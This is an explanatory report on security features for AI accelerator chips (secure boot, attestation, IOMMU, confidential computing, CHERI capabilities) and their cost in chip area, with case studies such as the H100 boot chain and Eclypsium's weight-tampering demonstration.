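# Hardware security features for AI accelerators and what they cost in chip area

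## The parts of an AI accelerator and who might attack them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to run the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops are others. These chips hold valuable models and other people's data, and vendors have begun to build security features into them. Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of firmware before it runs, and attestation sends a remote user a signed report of what the chip is running. Memory checks stop a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. Confinement limits which parts of the machine a hardware block or a driver can reach. Confidential computing prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering a job. Each feature takes up silicon that could otherwise do arithmetic,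 so a designer has to choose which to include based on what the chip contains and who is likely to attack it.

### One inference job, from host to chip and back

Running a trained model to answer a chatbot user's question is an inference job. It begins on the host, the ordinary server whose CPU controls the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs are the best example because researchers have concentrated on GPUs. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found little security work on TPUs or on the newer chips made for language models.

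A program written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, has host functions that run on the CPU and GPU kernels (functions that many threads run at once) that run on the accelerator. The host functions can command the GPU only through a runtime library, which passes their requests to the driver. The driver runs inside the host's operating system with its full privileges. It allocates GPU memory, submits commands and isolates each process's memory from the others', as Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach*, a paper on attacks against these GPUs.

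The user's text now has to reach the GPU, as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) did when the service started. On most servers, both travel over PCIe, the standard bus for attaching devices to a computer. NVIDIA's newest machines connect the Rubin GPU to a CPU named Vera with a faster link. NVIDIA describes the two chips' memories as a single address space, so a program can treat them as one pool.

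Before any arithmetic starts, the job depends on several small engines on the GPU, most of them processors that run NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA publishes little about them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles by intercepting the software's traffic with an H100 data-centre GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and verifies the signatures on the firmware that the GPU System Processor will run.
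- The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the chip and manages its resources. The driver sends it commands, of which the researchers decoded 1,588 types.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts incoming data. It also appears to produce the chip's attestation reports, though an NVIDIA talk credited the FSP with that job.
- Copy engines move data between host memory and GPU memory.

The number of command types matters, because each one is an entry point into privileged firmware for anyone who controls the driver.

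A GPU does its arithmetic in repeated compute blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A Rubin GPU has 224 of them. An SM runs its threads in groups called warps, whose threads execute the same instruction in lockstep as long as they follow the same path through the program. The GA100, an older NVIDIA chip, has 128 SMs, each running up to 64 warps of 32 threads, for a total of up to 262,144 threads (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026, *CHERI-SIMT*). Each thread keeps its working values in private registers, so the register file, the on-chip storage that holds them all, can reach many megabytes and takes up a large share of the silicon. A protection that widens registers adds bits to every register of every thread. Each SM also has a scratchpad, a small fast memory through which its threads exchange results.

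Anything too large for the SMs is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Rubin has up to 288 GB of it. HBM holds the weights, the user's text, the compiled GPU kernels and the tables that control memory access. The weights and text must be in plaintext while the SMs work on them, even on a GPU that encrypts its traffic with the host. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so NVIDIA's Rubin racks connect 72 GPUs with NVLink, a direct GPU-to-GPU link that constantly carries data for the same job. When the model's last layer finishes, the answer goes back to host memory.

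Other accelerators arrange these parts differently. Chips made only for neural networks tend to follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves an eavesdropper with only coarse timing information. Many accelerators in phones share the CPU's memory instead of having their own. This makes a running job easier for a compromised operating system to reach, according to *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 designs for protected execution on accelerators.

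### Page tables, direct memory access and the IOMMU

A GPU kernel uses virtual addresses, which a memory management unit translates into physical addresses by looking them up in page tables. These tables divide memory into fixed-size blocks called pages. Each process has its own tables and cannot address a page unless an entry in them points to it. The driver uses this restriction to keep two customers' jobs apart on a shared GPU.

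Lin and colleagues describe an NVIDIA page table entry as containing a 46-bit physical page number, flags that mark the page as read-only or privileged, and a two-bit "aperture" field that records whether the page is in the GPU's own memory or the host's. The tables are stored in GPU memory and can end up next to ordinary data. An attacker who changes a few bits of one entry could redirect a GPU kernel to another customer's weights or to the host's memory.

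The GPU reads and writes host memory through direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU in the transfer. DMA is fast, but without a check it would let any attached device read everything in host memory. The IOMMU, a unit between the devices and host memory, performs this check using its own page tables, which the host's operating system fills in. If a device requests a page that these tables do not list for it, the request fails.

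The IOMMU protects the host from the accelerator but not the other way around, because the host writes the IOMMU's tables. It may also be off, which *GPUThor* (2026), another paper on GPU memory attacks, describes as a common default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Even when the IOMMU is on, it has to let the GPU write to the buffers shared with the driver. Lin and colleagues corrupted data in those buffers and gained full control of a host.

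### Why accelerator code has memory bugs

Page tables control access by whole pages, so they do not separate variables within a page. The smallest page on these GPUs is 4 KB, enough for 1,024 four-byte integers, and NVIDIA's driver prefers 2 MB pages. The program must keep variables within a page separate, but programmers mostly write GPU kernels in CUDA or OpenCL, which derive from C and C++ and do not check pointers.

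In an example from Naylor and colleagues, a CUDA function declares two integers, `data` and `secret`, sets a pointer, `ptr`, to the address of `data`, and prints `ptr[1]`. In C, that expression means the integer one place after the one `ptr` points to. The compiler happened to put `secret` there, so the function prints the secret. No error occurs, because the page tables allow the thread to read that page.

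This is a failure of spatial memory safety, the property that a program stays inside the bounds of each object it uses. Temporal memory safety means that a program uses an object only while that object is still allocated. If a program frees a block of memory but keeps the old pointer, and the system then gives the block to another object, using the old pointer reads or overwrites that object's contents. Naylor and colleagues cite studies of CPU code that attribute about 70% of the security vulnerabilities in major software projects to these two kinds of bugs.

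The evidence on GPU code is thinner but supports the same conclusion. An earlier survey found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU applications from standard benchmark suites. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes an automated search of 14 CUDA programs, some of which use NVIDIA's closed-source libraries for decoding images and running neural networks. The search found 43 bugs, 40 of which the maintainers have fixed. Some were data races or reads of uninitialised memory rather than memory-safety errors. Using a separate tool also called *CuFuzz*, Singh, Na and colleagues (2026) found 122 vulnerabilities in widely used benchmarks, though benchmark code is a weak guide to what runs in production. Such errors are a problem partly because of limited tooling. On CPUs, developers catch them with Google's AddressSanitizer, but CUDA has no equivalent because NVIDIA's libraries and compilers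 are closed. Developers use NVIDIA's own checker, Compute Sanitizer, instead.

Naylor and colleagues acknowledge that GPU code is generally less critical to security than CPU code, but the gap is closing. One of NVIDIA's compilers lets GPU code read and write the memory of the CPU process that launched it, so a stray pointer on the accelerator can now corrupt a program on the host. Hardware can check these memory accesses using capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own bounds and permissions, or using schemes that take less chip area and keep bounds in a table or attach tags to memory.

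### Four attackers and what they want

The model's weights are the most obvious target because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential computing for inference. User data is also valuable, because people put source code, business plans and medical details into their prompts. Some attackers would rather change the model's answers. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights so that it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The company says such an attack takes under a minute. Other attackers use the accelerator only to get into the host.

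A malicious tenant is a cloud customer who runs hostile code on an accelerator that other customers may share. The tenant wants to steal those customers' weights and data or take control of the host. Wang and colleagues describe an "evil task" that runs beside the victim's and either watches it or reads its memory through altered page tables. Ordinary bugs in GPU kernels are of limited use to such a tenant, who can already run any kernel they like but is still confined by the page tables. The tenant needs a flaw in the page tables, the driver or the firmware. Kernel bugs matter far more to an outsider who runs no code and sends a crafted image or prompt to someone else's service, because a buggy image decoder may be the only way in.

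The operator of the machine starts with much more power, and so does malware that has taken over the host's operating system. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker with administrator rights on the host can potentially read a job's data there without attacking the accelerator. Cohere's *Security Model*, written for its encrypted model-hosting service, says that a cloud provider can read anything in host memory unless the customer uses confidential computing. When an H100 is in its normal mode, the host's administrators can also read and change its control registers and memory over PCIe. A hostile host might drop, repeat or reorder tasks, or send the whole job to an emulated accelerator that records everything. Nobody can stop an operator from switching the machine off, but customers mostly fear that these attackers will steal weights and user data or quietly alter results.

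Someone with physical access, such as a technician or anyone holding a stolen server, can clip probes onto the wires between chips, or pull out memory modules and read them on another machine before the contents fade. Encryption does not always prevent attacks on memory. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers an attack in which a device wired in at the memory modules replays old encrypted data to the CPU. HBM is harder to tap because its wires run inside the package, and Gu and colleagues say that trying to open the package would probably destroy the chip. An attacker who leaves the package shut can still measure its power draw or radio emissions, or disturb its supply voltage to cause errors, usually to obtain weights or user data. Lee and colleagues add that some of these measurements no longer need physical access, because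 power-monitoring software can supply them remotely.

An attacker in the supply chain can reach the chip before its buyer does. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports firmware bypasses on servers and counterfeit chips in global distribution channels. Further upstream, an attacker could add a hardware trojan, which is a hidden circuit, through a design block from another company or at the factory. The trojan could leak data or produce false results, and it will pass the factory's tests if it triggers rarely enough. A supply-chain attacker wants lasting access to whatever the chip later runs. Tampering with firmware is easier than adding a trojan, and a hostile operator can do it too, so signature checks on firmware work against both attackers.

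### Choosing which attackers count

Because these attackers have different kinds of access, a feature that blocks one may do nothing about another. Bounds checks on GPU code do not stop a technician with a probe. Encrypting the link to the host does not protect against a bug in an image decoder, which works on the data after decryption. An IOMMU protects a trusted host from an untrusted accelerator, whereas confidential computing is designed for cases where the host is untrusted. The 51 designs that Wang and colleagues reviewed usually combined several mechanisms, but many had no memory encryption and so no defence against physical attacks on memory.

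No single feature covers all four attackers, so the first design step is to choose which ones to defend against. An AI company that runs only its own models in its own building can mostly ignore the tenant, but should still worry about the outsider with the crafted image, insiders, and where its parts come from. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to strangers has to start with the tenant. A company that puts its weights in someone else's data centre has to treat the operator as an attacker, regardless of the contract. A buyer judging a vendor's claims should first check which attacks the vendor excludes from them. For NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, these include outages and probing inside the package.

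| Attacker | Main aims | Features meant to stop them | What those features leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tenant | Other customers' weights and data; control of the host | Page tables, partitions between tenants and the IOMMU; capabilities, bounds tables or memory tags | Leaks through shared hardware; bit flips in page tables |
| Compromised host or operator | Weights, user data, false results | Confidential computing with attestation; secure boot against altered firmware | Outages |
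| Someone with physical access | Weights, user data | Encrypted links and memory encryption; memory inside the package | Probing inside the package; power and radio measurements |
| Someone in the supply chain | Lasting access; false results | Secure boot; attestation with a key unique to each chip | Trojans in the silicon itself |

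## Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot and attestation are the usual defences against an operator or supplier who replaces an accelerator's firmware. Firmware enables and configures many of the chip's other protections, so those protections also depend on secure boot and attestation.

### From boot ROM to running firmware

When a chip powers on, its first processor starts at a fixed address in the boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set during manufacturing. Neither an attacker nor the vendor can rewrite this code, so any bug in it is permanent, and designers keep it short for that reason. The boot ROM code mainly fetches the next piece of code, from flash memory or from a buffer that the host has filled, and runs that code only if it is genuine.

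To check the firmware's signature, the ROM needs the vendor's public key. A key can be thousands of bits long, so many designs store only its hash, a short fingerprint, in fuses, which are tiny on-chip links that nobody can restore once the manufacturer has blown them. The firmware image arrives with the full public key and a signature. The ROM hashes the key and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it copies the image into memory that the host cannot write to, then uses the key to check the signature on the copy. If the ROM checked the image in shared memory before copying it, an attacker could swap in different code between the two steps.

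The ROM then jumps to the new code, called the first mutable code because it is the earliest stage the vendor can still update. This code checks the next stage in the same way, and so on until the main firmware is running. If a check fails, the chip stops or loads a recovery image.

Signatures alone do not prevent rollback. Suppose version 4 of the firmware has a serious bug that the vendor fixes in version 5. Version 4's signature is still valid, so an attacker who can write to the flash memory can reinstall it and exploit the bug. To prevent this, each image carries a security version number, and the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses. After the update, the firmware blows another fuse and the ROM stops accepting version 4. A simple counter made of 32 fuses allows only 32 such steps in the chip's life, so a vendor has reason to save them for security fixes.

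These steps also restrict honest owners. Servers with version 1.8.0 or later of NVIDIA's Secure AI firmware cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to a Cybersecurity News (2026) checklist that promotes Eclypsium's products. If the new version breaks something, the operator has to wait for a fix.

Debug ports also need to be locked. Engineers use them to halt a new chip's processor, read its memory and change its registers, so anyone with a probe could use an open port to skip the signature check. Fuses therefore record whether a chip is in testing or in production, and the production setting closes the port. Engineers need the port again when a chip comes back for repair. A common solution is to open it only in response to a signed request, after the chip has made its secrets unreadable. Remote users should also be able to find out whether the port is open. A Hot Chips (2023) presentation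 on Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, lists the debug mode among the things a root of trust has to track.

A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's private key signed the image and that nobody has changed it since. The code may still have flaws: if the image contained a buffer overflow when the vendor signed it, it will pass verification and run with the overflow intact.

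### How a remote customer checks a chip

Secure boot happens inside the chip, where a remote customer cannot see it. Measured boot creates a record for that customer. Each boot stage computes a hash of the next stage's code before that code runs, and stores the hash as a "measurement". Measured boot does not block any code from running, so chips commonly use it together with secure boot.

The difficulty is that malicious firmware could simply send out the hashes of good firmware. A common solution is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Each chip has a unique secret that only its boot ROM can read. The ROM mixes this secret with the hash of the first mutable code to produce a new secret, called a compound device identifier (CDI). It then locks the original away until the next reset and passes on only the CDI.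 The next stage repeats the step:

- CDI₁ = KDF(device secret, hash of stage 1)
- CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, hash of stage 2)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation. Anyone with the inputs can compute the output, but nobody can work backwards from it to the device secret. Each stage's signing key comes from its compound device identifier (CDI), and the previous stage issues a certificate for that key that lists the stage's measurement (its hash). If an attacker gets an altered stage 1 to run, its hash changes, and so do its CDI and signing key. The certificate for the new key lists the altered hash, and the attacker cannot compute the genuine version's key without the device secret.

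Attestation is only as reliable as its inputs. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification from an open-source project for embedded software, calls for inputs that cover every security-relevant property of the program about to run. A hash of the code, the traditional input, is not enough because the same code can be safe with one configuration and unsafe with another.

To check a chip, the customer's software (the verifier) sends it a fresh random number. The chip returns its measurements and the random number in a signed attestation report. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key up to the vendor's root certificate, checks that the vendor has not revoked any of them, and verifies the signature. The random number shows that the report is new. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the vendor's published reference values. If every check passes, the customer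 can send the chip its model weights or the key that decrypts them.

### The boot chain of an NVIDIA H100

The H100 in its confidential mode shows how these pieces fit together in a shipping product. Gu and colleagues reconstructed its start-up sequence, which involves the small engines that run NVIDIA's firmware:

1. Some systems have a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736, beside the GPU. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and the FSP's own boot ROM checks it again.
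2. NVIDIA's driver takes two images from its release package and places them in ordinary, unprotected host memory. One is the first mutable code for the GPU System Processor (GSP). The other is the GSP's main firmware, called the resource manager. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the first image and its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first mutable code into the GPU, verifies its signature and lets it run.
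4. The first mutable code reserves some GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it, verifies it and starts it.
5. The driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol by which devices authenticate each other and agree on keys. The session produces a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for the Secure Processor (SEC2) and 32 for the copy engines.

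NVIDIA can update the GSP's firmware without rewriting the card's flash memory because the firmware comes with the driver. Both images pass through memory that a hostile host can alter, but the GPU verifies them after copying them in.

The customer's verifier runs in a virtual machine that the CPU protects from the rest of the host. It then requests evidence and collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The driver's copy of the root certificate might be fake, so the verifier replaces it with its own. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

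Next, the verifier fetches the attestation report. The key that signs it is derived from a secret in the GPU's fuses and from firmware measurements, much as in DICE. The report contains 64 measurement records and the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these version numbers to download reference files from another NVIDIA service, then checks each record against the values those files allow. If all the checks pass, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

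NVIDIA has documented only some of this sequence, and the evidence is weakest for what happens inside the GPU:

| Part of the sequence | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The order: external controller, FSP, GSP, SEC2 | A post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum |
| How the driver loads the GSP's firmware | NVIDIA's open-source driver, which the researchers modified to record each step |
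| The certificates and the comparison with reference values | Data that the researchers intercepted from the driver and from NVIDIA's verification software |
| SEC2 signs the report, and only SEC2 can read the device's identity key | NVIDIA's patents; a talk by NVIDIA staff credits the FSP with attestation |
| How the GSP starts SEC2 | Unknown beyond the forum post, because it happens inside the GPU |
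| On Blackwell, the next generation, SEC2 can start the GSP | Inference from the driver's code |

Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no security difference whether the FSP or SEC2 signs the report, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is fair from a customer's point of view, but the distinction matters for judging how much code could leak the identity key, because a bug in the engine that holds the key is worse than a bug in one that does not. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the SPDM session opens before or after the resource manager starts. Researchers without access to the firmware cannot easily settle such points.

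### A vendor's own root of trust or an open one

NVIDIA designed the H100's engines itself and keeps most of their firmware closed. The best-known open alternative for data-centre chips is Caliptra, which began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Caliptra is a block of hardware logic, boot ROM and firmware that chipmakers build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware organisation that hosts the code, aims it at CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and data processing units (DPUs, network cards with their own processors).

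Caliptra was originally designed to measure and report, while the rest of the chip kept its own boot process. In a CHIPS Alliance (2025) presentation, the chip's existing root of trust starts at the same time as Caliptra and sends it measurements. Because Caliptra can sign only the measurements it receives, its report will be authentic but incomplete if the vendor's boot code leaves out a component. Version 2 adds standard ways to update firmware and recover from a bad image, according to CHIPS Alliance.

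OpenTitan, which Google started with the non-profit lowRISC, is an open design for a complete root of trust with its own processor. A company can manufacture it as a separate chip or build it into a larger one. A separate chip takes no area from the accelerator's die and can check the accelerator's firmware before it starts, as Microchip's controller does for the H100. But its connection to the accelerator runs across the circuit board, where someone with physical access can reach it.

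With an open design, outsiders can inspect the code before it goes into silicon. NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed Caliptra's ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware for Microsoft. It found flaws, then one more while checking the fixes, and the Caliptra team had corrected them all by 13 October 2023. Finding ROM bugs early is especially valuable because nobody can patch them later. Gu and colleagues had no comparable public review of the H100's firmware available to them. An audit of the shared design does not cover the parts the chipmaker supplies, which include the fuses, the memories, the source of random numbers and the boot code that sends measurements to Caliptra.

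Designers must also decide where the device's secret comes from. NVIDIA burns each GPU's identity key into its fuses during manufacturing and issues a matching certificate. This is simple, but the factory has to be trustworthy, because anyone who copied the key there could later pass off an emulator as a real GPU. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own secret from a random source and export only the public key. The secret is never exposed to the factory, but the factory still has to make sure that each public key it certifies belongs to a real chip.

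Control over a chip after its sale depends on who handles revocation. A vendor may need to withdraw a chip's certificate because its key has leaked, retire a signing key, or block an old firmware version. NVIDIA runs the services that list revoked certificates and supply reference measurements. Customers can set stricter rules, such as rejecting firmware below a certain version, but cannot easily do without these services. With Caliptra, only the vendor writes the firmware, but the machine's owner also authorises it, so a cloud provider can hold back a version it has not tested.

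These designs take up a mostly fixed amount of chip area. A root of trust needs a small processor, some ROM and working memory, cryptographic circuits, a random source and fuses. A chip needs one root of trust, or a handful of engines as in the H100, however many SMs it has, and the registers and arithmetic units stay the same size. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so each square millimetre of security engines takes up about 0.12% of it. Area figures from different vendors are hard to compare unless they include the memories and fuses and state the manufacturing process. The version also affects the area, because Caliptra 2.0 adds circuits for signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

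### Ways a verified chip can still fail

The most direct failure is a bug in genuine firmware. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes one in the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA sold for mining cryptocurrency. The card uses the same silicon as the A100 data-centre GPU, with most of the computing power and memory disabled. Krohn and his collaborators found that only firmware imposed these limits. They exploited an overflow in one of NVIDIA's own boot modules and restored the card's full 200 teraflops and 64 GB of memory, up from 8 or 10 GB.

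NVIDIA encrypts its boot code, but the key for its test versions was guessable, which let the group read the code and find the overflow. That key only kept the code secret. If the group had obtained the private signing key, they would not have needed a bug, because the chip would have accepted any firmware they wrote. Vendors can prepare for such a leak by storing hashes of several public keys in the fuses. If one private key leaks, the vendor can sign with the next one and issue an update that blows a fuse to disable the leaked key's public key, though chips that never receive the update stay exposed.

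The attacker here was the card's owner, who had unlimited time and physical access. A cloud operator is in the same position towards its customers. Attestation might not reveal such an attack either. The measurement describes the code as it was when it loaded, and an attacker who hijacks that code through an overflow afterwards leaves the hash as it was. (The A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, so Krohn's group did not test this.)

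Rollback to an old version can defeat attestation as well as secure boot. The H100's verifier looks up reference values for the version listed in the attestation report. An old version with a known flaw is still genuine, so its measurements match and it passes, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference file or the customer requires a minimum version. Customers should set that minimum themselves.

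An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report does not cover the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU. The report does include "driver" measurements, and a developer who had loaded a modified kernel driver assumed that they covered it. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, they cover the VBIOS, the fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The CPU has to attest to the virtual machine that contains the driver, and researchers have forged CPU attestation reports by tapping the memory bus.

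The baseboard management controller (BMC) is another gap. This small computer on a server's motherboard lets administrators update firmware and restart the machine remotely, even when the server is off. A GPU can pass attestation while an attacker controls the BMC in the same server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a way to bypass the login on a widely used BMC product, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (August 2026) reported that thousands of servers were exposed to BMC flaws.

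Attestation also produces false alarms. When an H100-generation GPU has a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA's diagnostics can disable the channel by blowing fuses. The GPU still works normally, but the repair changes its measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so attestation can fail on a GPU that nobody has attacked. An operator who sees enough of these failures may start to ignore them. Designers therefore have to allow for legitimate repairs when choosing what to measure.

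### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Even if every component passes its checks at start-up, an attacker may be able to change what is in memory later. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration of this that the company carried out with NVIDIA. The researchers made a model tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home, and they altered weights to raise the predicted probability that China would invade Taiwan. The paper reports that users would not notice such an attack.

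The attack exploits what Eclypsium calls an "integrity gap". Software can verify a model's weights when it loads them, but afterwards they are ordinary data in host or GPU memory, which any component with enough privilege can change. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the company's warning that system prompts are exposed in the same way. The changes can be subtler than bad medical advice. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) describes Eclypsium's example of an attacker biasing a coding model towards unsafe software components. Geller adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

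Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker must first control either a DPU or the BMC, and that the relevant protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. The reply is consistent with the demonstration, which depended on those protections being off. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

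Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres for tampering and vulnerable firmware. It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). These interests don't make the demonstration wrong, and it is hard to dispute its central point that anyone who can write to a model's memory can change its answers. The coverage gives no estimate of how many data centres leave the protections off, which a buyer would need to know to judge the risk. The claim that an attack takes under a minute is also of limited use without knowing how long it takes to break into the DPU or BMC.

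The attackers changed the weights after loading, so stronger signature checks at start-up would not have helped. An IOMMU can limit which host memory a DPU may reach, and the H100's confidential mode blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory. Periodically hashing the weights could also catch a change, if the hashing code runs somewhere the attacker cannot write to.

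## Capability-based memory protection on compute and control cores

Secure boot accepts any code the vendor has signed, including its bugs. Capabilities catch some of those bugs at run time by checking every memory access. The best-developed version is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. CHERI extends an existing instruction set so that each pointer becomes a capability with its own bounds and permissions. Most C and C++ code needs only recompiling and perhaps a few small changes.

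A designer could add CHERI to an accelerator's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which run customers' GPU kernels, or to the small processors that boot and control the chip. The extra hardware in an SM repeats for thousands of threads, while a chip has only a handful of control processors. The added chip area differs so much that designers need to decide on each placement separately.

### The fields of a 32-bit capability

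On a 32-bit machine, an ordinary pointer contains only a 32-bit address. A capability is 64 bits long, plus a hidden tag bit. The field widths below come from version 9 of the CHERI instruction set, as listed by the processor company Codasip in *Let's make a standard for CHERI RISC-V* (2024).

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Permissions | 12 | Whether a program may read, write or execute through it, or load and store other capabilities |
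| Object type | 4 | Can mark the capability as sealed, so that code can pass it on but cannot use or change it until authorised code unseals it |
| Mode flag | 1 | Whether code running under this capability uses capabilities or ordinary addresses by default |
| Compressed bounds | 15 | The start and end of the memory it may reach |
| Tag (hidden) | 1 | Whether the other 64 bits are a valid capability |

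Two uncompressed bounds would need 65 bits. CHERI fits them into 15 by storing them relative to the address, much as a floating-point number stores a few significant digits and an exponent. Eight bits describe the start, six describe the end, and a flag marks whether some of those bits hold an exponent instead. Small objects get exact bounds, but the bounds of a large buffer lose their low-order bits, so the memory allocator has to align and pad the buffer or the capability would reach slightly into the next one.

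When the processor resets, it holds a few capabilities that together cover all of memory. Start-up code and the operating system derive every other capability from these, with instructions that can move the address, remove permissions or narrow the bounds. No instruction widens the bounds or restores a permission. If an allocator holds a capability for the whole heap and gives a program one for 400 bytes of it, the program cannot use that capability to reach the rest of the heap. The program can reach only the memory covered by the capabilities in its registers, plus whatever it can reach through capabilities stored in that memory.

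The tag prevents a program from writing 64 bits that look like a capability and then using them as one. Every register and every 64-bit word of memory has a tag. Writing ordinary data over part of a capability clears its tag, and no instruction lets a program set a tag on arbitrary data. Designers usually keep the tags for main memory in a reserved region that programs cannot address. A tag controller in front of the memory fetches each word with its tag. Naylor and colleagues note that with a cache for the tags, this adds almost no overhead, because many blocks of memory contain no capabilities and their tags compress well. A 64-bit machine has 128-bit capabilities and needs one tag bit for every 128 bits of memory, so the tags would take up about 2.25 GB of a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of HBM.

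On each load or store, the hardware checks that the tag is set, that the permissions allow the operation, and that every byte of the access is inside the bounds. If any check fails, it raises an exception. Between accesses, the address may move outside the bounds, because C programs legitimately create pointers just past the end of an array. If it moves too far for the compressed format to represent, the hardware clears the tag. These checks are deterministic. RISC-V International, which is standardising CHERI for the open RISC-V instruction set, uses the draft specification to contrast CHERI with schemes that rely on short random numbers, which an attacker could leak or guess.

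### Running the over-read again

In the earlier CUDA example, a function read a variable called `secret` through a pointer to its neighbour, `data`. A Cambridge poster, *Towards a CHERI-Enabled GPU* (2021), shows the addresses from one run without CHERI: `data` was at 0x3fffd30 and `secret` at 0x3fffd34. If the compiler lays out the variables in the same way for a CHERI machine, the program now runs as follows:

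1. For `ptr = &data`, the compiler adds an instruction that narrows the stack's capability to the four bytes of `data`. The lower bound of `ptr` is 0x3fffd30. Its upper bound is 0x3fffd34, the first byte it may not touch.
2. For `ptr[1]`, the thread adds four to the address and gets 0x3fffd34. This is one place past the end, which C allows, so nothing happens yet.
3. The thread tries to load four bytes starting at 0x3fffd34. They are all outside the bounds, so the hardware raises an exception and `printf` never receives the secret.

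The programmer did not have to change the function because the compiler sets the bounds for variables and the allocator sets them for buffers. The protection is only as precise as those bounds. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting database software to CHERI. Some of the code reserved one large region and divided it up itself, and by default every piece came with a capability for the whole region. The researchers had to add code to narrow each capability to its own piece. AI frameworks such as PyTorch also manage GPU memory in large pools, so their allocators would need the same change before CHERI could stop a pointer to one tensor from being used to access another.

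Bounds do not prevent use-after-free bugs either, because the old capability still looks valid after the program frees the memory. Software has to revoke it. *PICASSO* (2026), a paper on reducing the overhead of revocation, explains that capabilities keep no record of where they came from. Revoking one therefore means searching memory and registers for every copy and clearing the tags. The tags make this search exact because they distinguish pointers from numbers that look like them.

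### Why GPUs looked unsuitable

Doubling the width of a CPU core's registers takes relatively little chip area because there are few of them. The SM in Cambridge's prototype GPU has 65,536 registers (32 for each of 2,048 threads), which hold about 262 KB. CHERI adds 33 bits of metadata to each 32-bit register (the permissions, bounds and other fields, plus the tag). This adds about 270 KB, or 103%, to one of the largest structures on the chip. GPUShield had ruled out wider registers on GPUs for this reason and kept bounds in a table instead.

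CHERI also needs new instructions. A GPU has a separate execution unit, or lane, for each thread in a warp, so the simplest design puts the logic for these instructions in all 32 lanes. In a 2024 talk, *Exploring Memory-Safety Techniques on a SIMT-style RISC-V GPGPU*, Naylor said that adding CHERI to an existing GPU's instruction set and compiler would be a major effort for a small research group, so his team built its own GPU core, SIMTight, on RISC-V, which already had a CHERI compiler.

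### Storing the metadata once per warp

Suppose a warp is adding up an array, with each of its 32 threads reading a different element. The threads hold different addresses, but their pointers all came from the same capability for the array, so the bounds, permissions and tags are identical. The hardware can store one 33-bit copy of this metadata for the whole warp instead of 32 copies totalling 1,056 bits.

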